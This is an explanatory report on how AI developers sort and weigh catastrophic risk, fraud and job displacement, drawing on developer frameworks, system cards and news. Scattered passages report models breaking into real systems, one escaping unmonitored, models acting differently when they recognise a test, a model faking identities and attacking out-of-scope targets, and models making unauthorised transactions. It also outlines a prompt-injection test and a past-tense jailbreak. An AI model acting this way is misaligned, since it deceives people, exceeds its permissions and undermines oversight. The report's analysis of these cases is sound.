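# How AI developers weigh catastrophic risk, job displacement and fraud in the same general-purpose model

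## One model, three kinds of harm

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task, and its developer cannot list its uses in advance. The same model can draft a contract, repair a computer program, answer a customer's complaint or write a letter that tricks someone out of their savings. Companies that build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, therefore face harms that have little in common. A model may add to the risk of a catastrophe, take over work that people do for a living, or help a criminal deceive a victim. Developers handle these harms differently. They may delay a release because of some dangerous capabilities, but they rely mainly on usage rules and monitoring to limit fraud, and they address job displacement largely through research and public policy.

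The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however the developer puts it on the market, and that other firms can build into many products. *Recital 97* of the Act also distinguishes the model from the AI system around it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

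### Why developers cannot go use by use

The developer of a general-purpose model can't list what might go wrong the way a firm that sells software for reading X-rays can, partly because other companies often build the final product. One company may design a customer-service chatbot that runs on the developer's model, while the same model also sits inside products for hospitals, banks and schools. The developer sees only part of how its model is used in these products.

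During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of a model's internal values until the model produces suitable text. Nobody writes separate instructions for a task such as apologising to an angry customer. What the model learns is spread across those values, and researchers often cannot isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour. A developer therefore cannot simply remove the skill of writing scam emails and keep the skill of writing sales emails.

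Testing does not catch every problem. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training. In another study, models adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models, so those tests would not have revealed the increase in errors.

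*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) recommends that the use of a system should determine which risks are relevant ("foundation model" is a near-synonym for general-purpose model). This is sensible advice for a bank choosing a chatbot, but it is much harder to follow for the company that trained the model, which can only guess what each customer will do with it. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) offers a partial solution. It says developers should assess, before release, the features they can foresee in later products, such as access to software tools. Even so, most of what a developer can examine before release is the model's capabilities.

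### Existential risk, catastrophic risk, job displacement and fraud

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or very large economic damage. The two differ enormously in scale, though people often conflate them. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses. An incident that killed 60 people would pass that threshold without threatening humanity's survival.

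Developers' thresholds concern catastrophe. They assess existential risk indirectly, by testing for capabilities that could plausibly contribute to an extreme outcome. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Fortune (2025) described the worry behind the third as models that improve themselves and escape human control.

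The cyber threshold is a concrete proxy for harms that can't be tested directly, such as human extinction, because a tester can record whether a model breaks into a hardened server. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level.

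Loss of control is the proxy closest to existential risk. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think such a scenario could end in human extinction, while others find it implausible. It would require a model with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against people's intentions, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Capability tests address only the first of these conditions. A model could cross a cyber threshold and cause nothing worse than an expensive outage. Untested combinations of abilities might also make a model dangerous even if it stays below every threshold.

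Job displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or pay by people whose work an AI system takes over. It includes workers who keep their jobs but lose half their shifts. Fraud is deceiving people or firms to get money or data, and scams are frauds aimed at individuals. CBS News' *AI scams in Georgia and South Florida* describes the familiar "grandparent scam", in which criminals clone a relative's voice from online recordings, then call to say that the relative is in trouble and needs money at once.

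### Where a developer can act

**Goals and data.** A developer first decides what the model should do and what data it will learn from. The choice of data can reduce catastrophic risk. Research that Bengio and colleagues cite found that filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. Fraud has no comparable data to remove, because scam letters use ordinary persuasive prose, and a model trained without any would be a poor writing assistant. For jobs, the goal matters more than the data. A developer that sets out to build an agent (a system that pursues a goal with little supervision) to handle support calls from start to finish has made a choice about labour. Some researchers want developers to favour AI that complements workers, though it is often hard to predict which systems will.

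Developers first train a model on large amounts of text and other material, then refine its behaviour by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. During this second stage, they can teach it to refuse requests. Refusal works best when the request itself looks dangerous, such as a question about how to weaponise a pathogen. It is less effective against fraud, because a fraudster's request for a polite message about an overdue payment can look the same as a legitimate business's. Refusal doesn't address job displacement, because customers want the work done and developers are training the model to do it well.

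A dangerous enough model can also do damage during training, before it has any customers, whereas fraud and job displacement mostly occur once customers use it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident and the early results on Astra as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Monitoring is now mandatory for OpenAI's most capable training runs and uses roughly 20% more computing power.

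Developers test directly for capabilities that serve as proxies for catastrophic risk, but models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Tests can also measure capabilities useful for fraud. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. That result shows that the capability exists, but it is of little use for predicting how many people will lose money. Similarly, tests built from real work tasks indicate which occupations are exposed but do not reliably predict employment or wages.

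The developer decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. It can start with a small group of vetted users, sell access through an online service it controls, or publish the model's weights, the internal numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. It cannot recall the weights once it has published them. Restricting access can reduce both catastrophic risk and fraud. A slower rollout, which researchers have proposed as a response to job displacement, could also give workers and employers time to adjust.

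After release, developers monitor how their models are used and often close accounts that they catch in criminal activity. This is useful against fraud, because scams are repeated and stopping them late still protects the next victims. It is a weaker defence against catastrophe, because one successful attempt may be enough to cause it. It usually can't address job displacement, because a company that uses a model to run its call centre with fewer people is a paying customer following the rules. The developer can do little more than collect data on the effects on jobs.

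### A model that can talk and use software

A model that can hold a long, convincing conversation and use software to open a customer's record, change a booking or issue a refund has the skills of a call-centre worker. Bloomberg's reporting in the Los Angeles Times' *Thousands of customer service workers face the axe as AI takes over* (2026) gives several examples of employers reducing these jobs. Microsoft's customer-service workforce fell from about 50,000 to 40,000 in recent years, partly through AI, according to a person familiar with the operations. Brink's Home Security used AI to cut call volume by about two-thirds and went from roughly 800 call-centre workers to 400, mostly by moving people or not replacing those who left. Commonwealth Bank of Australia shed hundreds of chat-support workers, many of them contractors near Johannesburg, though it points to more than 140 new roles in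 Australia. Salespeople at several technology companies said they routinely pitch these tools as a way to lower labour costs.

Reporters look for striking cases like these. In a Gartner survey of 275 service leaders, only 21% had cut human agents because of AI, by 16.7% on average (Gibson, 2026, *AI's effect on customer service headcount*). If all the organisations were the same size, this would be about 3.5% of agents across the whole sample. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, but that figure includes every cause of decline, so it doesn't show how much is due to AI. Job displacement in this occupation is real, but so far it is much smaller than headlines about individual firms suggest.

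A scammer can use the same model. Investment fraud often depends on weeks of friendly messages before anyone mentions money, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* notes that the Southeast Asian criminal groups behind much of it use trafficked people as forced labour. A conversational model can do some of this work. For 2025 the FBI counted more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with $893 million in losses, out of total reported losses above $20 billion. The FBI believes the AI figures may be too low because many victims cannot tell that AI was involved.

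The developer may find it very hard to tell the two customers apart, because a support agent and a fraudster both ask for account numbers. They differ in who is asking and what happens to the money, but the conversation may not show either.

Bengio and colleagues compare a customer-service chatbot with a more autonomous system that has access to cloud computing. Unlike the chatbot, the second system could set up new computing resources or copy a model's weights elsewhere. Both could use the same underlying model, but they differ in the importance of the systems they can access, the channels through which they can act, and the actions that people have authorised them to take.

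Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet operate alone for long enough to escape human control. Events the following summer make that judgement less certain. Axios reported growing evidence that leading models can plan and carry out attacks in pursuit of broader goals, especially with lowered safeguards, and Anthropic found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. A break-in is still well short of loss of control in the strict sense, where people cannot regain control or can do so only at extreme cost. But it is reasonable to ask whether an agent with broad permissions could escape human control, even if the question sounds absurd for a refund chatbot.

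### Different harms, one release

| | Catastrophe | Fraud | Job displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Disputed, especially for loss of control | Already happening | Already happening in some occupations; the eventual scale is disputed |
| Size | Dozens of deaths or $1 billion in one incident, and possibly far worse | About $40,000 per AI-related complaint to the FBI in 2025 | A job, or part of one, for each person affected |
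| Speed | Possibly a single sudden event | Minutes to months for each victim | Often years, partly through unfilled vacancies |
| Victims | Potentially anyone | The person or firm deceived | Workers, often contractors in other countries |
| Cause | Misuse, or a system outside human control | Misuse | A product that works as its buyer intended |

The three kinds of harm are hard to compare in dollars. The AI-related losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 came close to the $1 billion in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but they came from thousands of separate crimes, and the definition concerns a single incident. Microsoft says that AI saves it about $750 million a year in customer-service costs. Some of that is presumably pay that people no longer receive, but it appears in the company's accounts as a gain.

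A developer can attach different safeguards to different harms and give some customers more access than others. But when the same ability serves call centres, scammers and autonomous agents, the developer cannot release a separate model for each. Withholding the model because of a cyber capability therefore also delays its use by call centres and scammers. If the developer releases it because the catastrophic risk looks acceptable, the release also brings fraud and job losses, even if nobody considered them in the decision.

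## How developers sort harms into categories

A harm category is a group of harms that a developer assesses together, using tests, staff and rules specific to that group. Developers need categories because nobody can write a test for harm in general, and because a specialist in pathogens is unlikely to be much help in assessing fraud. How a company defines its categories affects who looks for a problem and what they can do when they find one.

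### Harms, hazards, causes and victims

In the grandparent scam, the harm is the money the victim loses and the distress that follows. Voice cloning is a hazard because it can lead to harm, though it can also give a voice back to someone who has lost theirs. The cause is a criminal who decides to use it, and the victim group is older people.

A developer that confused different ways of sorting harms could end up with a list containing "voice cloning", "criminal misuse", "financial loss" and "harm to older people". A phone call in which a criminal used a cloned voice to steal an older person's savings would belong under all four headings. Four teams might each count it, or each might assume that another team was dealing with it. A call-centre worker who lost her job to the same model would appear only under "financial loss", alongside the victims of theft.

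*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,612 risks from 65 published classifications. Some classifications sorted causes, such as people creating dangerous AI by mistake, while others sorted specific hazards or harms, such as noisy training data. The researchers couldn't fit both into one scheme, so they built two. The causal scheme records whether a person or an AI system causes the risk, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The domain scheme groups risks by subject.

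The causal scheme separates misuse from accidents, but it doesn't clearly separate fraud from job displacement. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional when it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. That covers both a scammer who wants someone's savings and an employer who buys an AI system to cut staff. In both cases a person knowingly causes the harm after the model's release, even though the scammer is committing a crime and the employer usually isn't. Catastrophic risks have no single place in this scheme. A terrorist who uses a model to build a weapon gets the same labels as the scammer, but in a loss-of-control scenario the AI system is the cause and perhaps nobody intended the outcome.

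### Anthropic's five dimensions

Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) describes a framework that sorts harms by what they affect. It has five dimensions, and the company expects to add more:

- physical impacts, on bodily health and well-being;
- psychological impacts, on mental health and cognitive functioning;
- economic impacts, meaning financial consequences and effects on property;
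- societal impacts, on communities, institutions and shared systems; and
- impacts on individual autonomy, meaning personal decisions and freedoms.

For each dimension, Anthropic considers how likely the harm is, how large it would be, who it would affect and how long it would last. It also considers what causes the harm, how much the technology contributes to it, and how feasible it is to reduce it. The framework complements the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals only with catastrophic risks.

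Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says that staff use the framework when they write usage rules and decide how to enforce them, and that it is not "a formal grading system". Staff can use it to consider a scam victim's distress as well as the financial loss, but it doesn't include a score for ranking the victim's harm against a displaced worker's.

An engineered pathogen would belong mainly under physical impacts, although a pandemic also damages economies and institutions. Fraud and job displacement are both primarily economic harms, though they need different responses. Fraud also has psychological effects that can outlast the financial ones, and job displacement becomes a societal harm too when a large employer in a small town cuts its staff.

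Anthropic's other factors do distinguish fraud from job displacement. Fraud involves lying to the victim, while job displacement may follow from a lawful decision to reorganise a department. The technology's contribution is uncertain in both cases, because a scammer might have managed with a telephone and a script, and an employer might have made the same cuts without AI. The two harms differ most in the feasibility of mitigation, because closing accounts works against scammers but not against employers who follow the rules.

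Neither of Anthropic's two worked examples covers job displacement. One concerns computer use, a model's ability to operate software through its ordinary interface. Anthropic looked at banking platforms and financial software, where unauthorised automation could assist fraud, and at communication tools, which criminals could use for phishing (messages that trick people into handing over data). It then set stricter enforcement thresholds and adopted hierarchical summarisation, a form of monitoring in which an automated system summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse across an account. This works well for detecting scams, because a message about an overdue payment looks innocent until it is seen alongside thousands of others like it. A model that can operate office software can also do a clerk's work, but Anthropic does not list this among the concerns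 in the example.

In the other example, Anthropic weighed individual and societal impacts when deciding how Claude 3.7 Sonnet should respond to ambiguous requests. It reports 45% fewer unnecessary refusals.

### Sorting by mechanism and by subject

Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how the harm comes about. Their categories are malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. Fraud falls under malicious use, together with blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, while labour-market effects fall under systemic risks. This is more useful to a developer choosing a response than grouping fraud and job displacement together as economic harms. A developer can respond to malicious use by stopping the user and to a malfunction by fixing the system, but job displacement may involve no malicious user or faulty system.

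The drawback of this scheme is that it splits up catastrophic risk. Biological weapons and cyberattacks come under malicious use, while loss of control comes under malfunctions. A company that organised its staff this way would have one team for both scam letters and nerve agents, and another for models that escape human control.

The label "systemic risk" also causes confusion. Bengio and colleagues note that the EU AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A company that says it assesses systemic risks may therefore mean risks involving weapons rather than job losses.

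Slattery and colleagues' domain scheme has seven subject areas and 24 subdomains, but the boundaries are still awkward. The subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation also includes plagiarism, so cheating on an essay falls in the same category as a romance scam. Job displacement falls under two subdomains. One covers inequality and declining job quality, including the automation of jobs, and the other covers AI that devalues human effort by reproducing creative work. An illustrator's loss of commissions to an image generator could fit either.

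Weapons also appear twice. One subdomain covers people who use AI to develop weapons or cause mass harm, and another covers AI systems with dangerous capabilities, including the ability to help develop weapons. Lists overlap when they mix acts, like the first, with hazards, like the second. Some overlap may be unavoidable in a scheme that covers more than 1,600 risks, but a developer that copied it would still have to decide which team is responsible for weapons risks.

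| Way of sorting | Catastrophe | Fraud | Job displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| By what the harm affects | Mainly physical; also societal and economic | Mainly economic; also psychological | Mainly economic; also societal |
| By mechanism | Malicious use or malfunction | Malicious use | Systemic risk |
| By subject | Weapons and mass harm; dangerous capabilities; AI pursuing its own goals | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Inequality and job quality; devaluation of human effort |

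Researchers discuss job displacement roughly as often as fraud. Of the documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed, 41% covered inequality and declining job quality, 40% covered fraud, and 57% covered cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. No document covered all 24 subdomains, and the average was eight. These figures measure how often documents mention a subject, not how dangerous experts think it is.

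### How far company and government lists diverged

Company rules from 2023 and 2024 gave workers much less attention. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares 16 policies from nine AI developers with eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. The researchers read the policies line by line and extracted 314 separate categories, which they arranged in four levels. The most detailed level has 11 entries for harassment, including trolling and doxxing, and no company's policy named more than six of them.

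None of the companies' policies covered what the study calls "disempowering workers". That category came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. The order warned against using AI in ways that worsen job quality, encourage undue surveillance of workers or cause harmful disruption to the labour force. The omission isn't surprising, because these policies restrict how customers use a model, and a company that sells AI as a way to save labour is unlikely to prohibit that use.

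Only DeepSeek and Baidu, both Chinese companies, had policies that mentioned "fraudulent schemes", but the other companies did not necessarily permit fraud. OpenAI had other rules related to fraud, though it described some of them in less detail after a revision in 2024, and every company's policy prohibited some other kinds of criminal activity. A company can seem to have missed a harm because the researchers used narrower categories than the company did.

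A longer list of risks isn't always better. Of the companies studied in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, DeepSeek had the widest coverage and was the only one that served all three jurisdictions. Some of the "risks" in Chinese companies' policies, such as subverting state power, reflect regulators' demands, which *AIR 2024* describes as amounting to censorship.

Mentioning a risk also doesn't create a duty to act on it. Counting non-binding recitals, which explain a law's aims, EU regulations referred to 23 of the study's 45 mid-level categories, but the AI Act's mandatory requirements covered only seven. The study also left out the safety frameworks that developers use to decide whether to release a model, so it can't show which harms influenced that decision.

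### What developers report with a new model

Developers publish a system card with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 had a section on economic impacts, including possible job losses. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) opens with a safety overview of seven points, none of which concerns jobs. The first point covers Astra's cyber capabilities, which reached OpenAI's Critical level. Three others cover whether the model behaves as intended and whether OpenAI can monitor it. Fraud appears in one clause, where OpenAI reports that Astra handles requests to plan violent attacks or commit fraud more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

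Several of the card's more detailed results cover behaviour that resembles fraud, but they don't measure whether the models help scammers. In simulated workplaces, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests, compared with 38.0% for Sol. When OpenAI gave the models instructions on when to ask the user for approval, the rates fell to 4.3% for Astra and 7.4% for Sol. A customer could lose money this way without anyone deceiving them, so this is a malfunction rather than fraud.

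Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, studied cases where the criminal deceives the model instead of a person. It hid instructions in material that the model would read, with aims that included data theft and unauthorised payments. The estimated success rate over 15 attempts was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

The UK AI Security Institute found that in simulated cybersecurity tests, Astra sometimes created fake identities to deceive software developers into accepting malicious code. It attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it is unclear whether it would behave this way in a real one. If it did, a category built around malicious users could miss the deception, because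 no human fraudster would be involved.

Developers publish results that matter for jobs, but they present them as measures of performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports gains in computer use and in office tasks that take many steps. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 64.7 on a test of tasks for clinicians, 4.2 points above Sol. That score might lead a hospital manager to buy the model and a junior doctor to worry about their job.

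### When a listed harm has no test or owner

Listing a harm can help a developer protect against it, though a broad list doesn't guarantee broad protection. While testing its computer-use tool before launch, Anthropic found that the tool could increase the production and distribution of spam. In response, its Safeguards team, which handles misuse, developed new ways to detect spam before the launch and gained the option of disabling the tool for suspicious accounts.

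Anthropic says that it may use red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to check whether a model will help with fraud, and its Safeguards team can block accounts. But its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets thresholds for some risks, sets none for fraud. Every three to six months, the company also publishes reports on the risks of its systems and on whether to continue developing and deploying them, and shares these with its board. Catastrophic risk can also affect which version of a model customers get. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

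Developers test much less for job displacement. In 2025, Anthropic described three kinds of evaluation before release: tests of whether the model follows the usage policy, assessments of high-risk areas such as weapons and cyber harm, and tests for bias. The bias tests include questions about jobs, but they measure whether the model's answers change with a person's gender, race or religion, not whether anyone might lose work.

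Anthropic studies that question through its Economic Index, launched in February 2025. By July 2026, it had published six editions, each based on millions of anonymised conversations. The data are useful evidence of how people use AI at work, but they come from models already in use, and no finding about lost jobs would cross one of the company's thresholds. Those thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development in key fields such as AI. Automating AI researchers' work can therefore trigger safeguards because of the catastrophic risk, not because the researchers might lose their jobs.

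## Which harms can stop a release

To let some harms stop a release, a developer must first set a severity threshold, which defines how bad an outcome has to be to count. The developer also needs release conditions, which are the requirements a model must meet before the company deploys it. These conditions apply once tests show that the model has reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a known pathogen. The capability threshold is a proxy for the harm itself.

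The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An explosion that killed 200 people would fall below that threshold. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

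### From a test result to a release decision

OpenAI's framework has two capability levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level creates a threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must guard against that threat during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

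OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. It rates a model Critical if the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat once someone connects it to the right equipment. OpenAI thinks that spreading the ability to create such threats could cause millions of deaths.

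To find out whether a model has reached one of these levels, OpenAI first decides which scores would suggest a problem, then runs automated tests. Its staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, and give it the best supporting software available, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower work such as laboratory studies.

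If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report that lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The panel then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

Crossing a threshold therefore tends to delay a release rather than forbid it. OpenAI can deploy a model with dangerous capabilities once it decides that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard that leaves a lot to judgement. It may also relax its requirements, within limits, if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

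The levels also trigger different conditions in different categories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the second version, points out that only cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. Its author was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially those for cybersecurity, and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

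Uncertainty about a risk on the list favours caution. OpenAI says in its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Fraud and job displacement have no thresholds, so uncertainty about them can't trigger similar caution. A developer might be quite unsure how many people a new model will put out of work and still have no reason, under its own rules, to delay the release.

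### Has OpenAI replaced the framework?

OpenAI appears to have kept the Preparedness Framework in use while it works on changes. In August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and the early results on Astra, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach, "one that builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The Next Web described this as a rewrite. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, still under the existing framework.

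In the 2025 text, OpenAI had expected a different order of events, in which it would update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It had also said that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met the Critical standard. By August it had introduced new security and monitoring requirements, but on 28 September it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. Regulators and engineers use safety cases in aviation and nuclear power, and OpenAI says it is building towards them.

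No replacement for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had appeared by early November. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed a revised Model Spec, the company's guidelines for how its models should behave, but no new framework. That month, OpenAI classified a new security model as Critical under the existing framework, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

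The biggest change is when OpenAI checks a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. At the research stage, OpenAI relies heavily on isolating the model from the internet because it can't yet be confident that the model will behave as intended. These reviews could catch a model that breaks out of its test environment, but are unlikely to catch one that is very good at office work and does exactly what its users ask.

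### Applying the five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which the company based partly on a framework from Meta. The risk must be:

- **plausible**, meaning that someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm;
- **measurable**, meaning that tests can closely track the potential for that harm;
- **severe**, meaning that there is a plausible way for the capability to cause harm on the scale OpenAI defines;
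- **net new**, meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with those perpetrators, using the tools of about 2021; and
- **instantaneous or irremediable**, meaning that people feel the severe harm at once, or that no feasible measure could prevent it after the event.

OpenAI has tracked pathogens under these criteria, but it has not published whether mass fraud or job displacement meets them. The table below is therefore an interpretation, not the company's own assessment.

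| Criterion | Engineered pathogen | Mass fraud | Job displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Disputable: the path is clear, the scale isn't | Disputable: depends on whether lost pay is "damage" |
| Measurable | Yes, through proxies | Partly | Poorly |
| Severe | Yes | Disputable | Disputable |
| Net new | Yes, for novices | Disputable | Probably |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Probably not | Probably not, but disputable |

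An engineered pathogen qualifies most easily, though the wording matters even here. It counts as "net new" because a novice could not have made one in 2021, even though governments ran biological weapons programmes long before chatbots existed. The tests are also proxies, since someone who gets good answers from a model still has to do the work. OpenAI asks models about five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to the release, including how to fix problems in the laboratory.

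Mass fraud may not be severe enough to stop a release. If "hundreds of billions" starts at $200 billion, the threshold is about ten times the total losses that the FBI recorded in 2025 and more than 200 times the losses in complaints that mentioned AI. The real gap is smaller, because many victims never report a fraud and the FBI's figures mostly leave out losses outside the United States, but it is hard to say how much smaller.

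Whether AI-assisted fraud is net new depends on how broadly one reads the criterion. Confidence tricks are ancient, but if a pathogen made by a novice counts as new because of who made it and what it cost, then one criminal holding thousands of convincing conversations at once might count as new for the same reason.

A more basic obstacle is that fraud reaches OpenAI's level of severity only as the sum of a very large number of separate crimes, committed over months or years. Counting enough of them to make the harm severe also makes it less instantaneous. The criterion applies to the severe harm as a whole, even though a retired couple can lose their savings in an afternoon, often permanently. A developer can close accounts and warn banks while the total harm is still building up.

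Job displacement could reach the economic threshold on fairly ordinary assumptions. If four million people each lost $50,000 a year in pay, the total would be $200 billion a year. OpenAI doesn't specify whether lost wages count as economic damage. An economist could reasonably argue that much of the loss doesn't count because it is a transfer, since employers would save money and customers might pay less. But fraud also transfers money, and few people would leave it out of a count of damage for that reason. A better reason to treat lost wages differently from fraud is that an employer is usually entitled to stop paying for work it no longer needs.

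Job displacement meets the measurement criterion least well, because a test of office tasks can't predict what employers will do. The last criterion is more open to dispute. The harm looks remediable if governments have the money and act in time to support people who lose their jobs and help them retrain. But if AI displaced workers across many occupations within a year or two, these measures might no longer be feasible.

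A risk must meet all five criteria, so mass fraud and job displacement stay off the list even if most of the disputed verdicts are wrong. The fifth criterion matters most, but it doesn't strictly exclude gradual harms, because OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, which is a process and not a single event. The company says it is concerned about a rapid acceleration in capabilities that people would find hard to follow and might be unable to reverse. The best argument for adding job displacement to the list is that it could be irreversible in a similar way.

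A harm can also be severe and still be left off the list. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities out of its tracked categories in 2025, even though a nuclear weapon could kill thousands of people. It explained that it can't fully study the risk because much of the necessary information is classified, and that anyone building a weapon would still need fissile material and specialised equipment. These capabilities became a "research category", one of five on a second list for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI commits to studying the risks on this second list and developing better tests for them. Neither fraud nor job displacement is on it.

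### What "single incident" leaves out

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But the Frontier Governance Framework uses a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework does, of more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident".

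The words "single incident" exclude a lot of harm. If criminals used a model to steal $10,000 from each of 200,000 people over a year, the total would be $2 billion, twice the threshold, but each theft would be far below it. If one group stole all the money in a coordinated campaign, a lawyer could perhaps argue that this was a single incident. That would be much harder to argue if the thefts were committed by thousands of scammers who had never met. Similarly, if a chatbot gave the same dangerous medical advice to 100 people, who then died in different towns over several months, it isn't clear that anyone would count their deaths as one incident.

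Job displacement fits the definition even less. A layoff might count as an event, but the wider harm comes from separate decisions by thousands of employers, including decisions not to hire. Lost wages may not be "property damages or losses" either.

A rule written around incidents is easier to enforce because a company can investigate an incident, find its cause and report it to a regulator by a deadline. It would struggle to do this for a small rise in fraud across a whole country, particularly if criminals were using several companies' models. However, such a rule ignores harms that are large only in total.

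OpenAI introduces the figures with the word "including", so the definition is not limited to them. The Frontier Governance Framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Harmful manipulation includes campaigns to influence elections, which need not kill anyone or destroy any property.

The loss-of-control category could even cover some fraud. It includes a model acting autonomously in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did the same, and California law treats obtaining property by false pretences as a form of theft. An AI agent that tricked people out of money without anyone directing it might therefore fall within the framework, while a human criminal using the same model to tell the same lies would usually be a matter for the usage rules. The victim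 would lose the same amount either way, but in the first case the developer has lost control of the model, which could lead to much worse things than theft.

### Other developers and the European Union

The EU AI Act covers a broader range of harms. Its definition of systemic risk includes significant effects on the EU market, and actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must be specific to the most capable models and able to spread at scale. It doesn't have to involve a single incident, so a large rise in fraud or widespread job losses could in principle qualify.

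The Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act, is narrower in its details. It specifies four systemic risks, including cyberattacks, that every covered developer must assess, and OpenAI's four categories correspond to them. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, using the Act's five broad areas of harm. Neither list includes fraud or employment. A developer could choose to examine mass fraud as a risk to society as a whole, but it would have to make that connection itself.

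This leaves much discretion to companies that may not want to use it. A developer that identified job displacement as a systemic risk would have to say how much displacement it considered acceptable and explain why it was selling a product designed to save labour. It would be easier to conclude that the risk was real but not specific to its most capable models.

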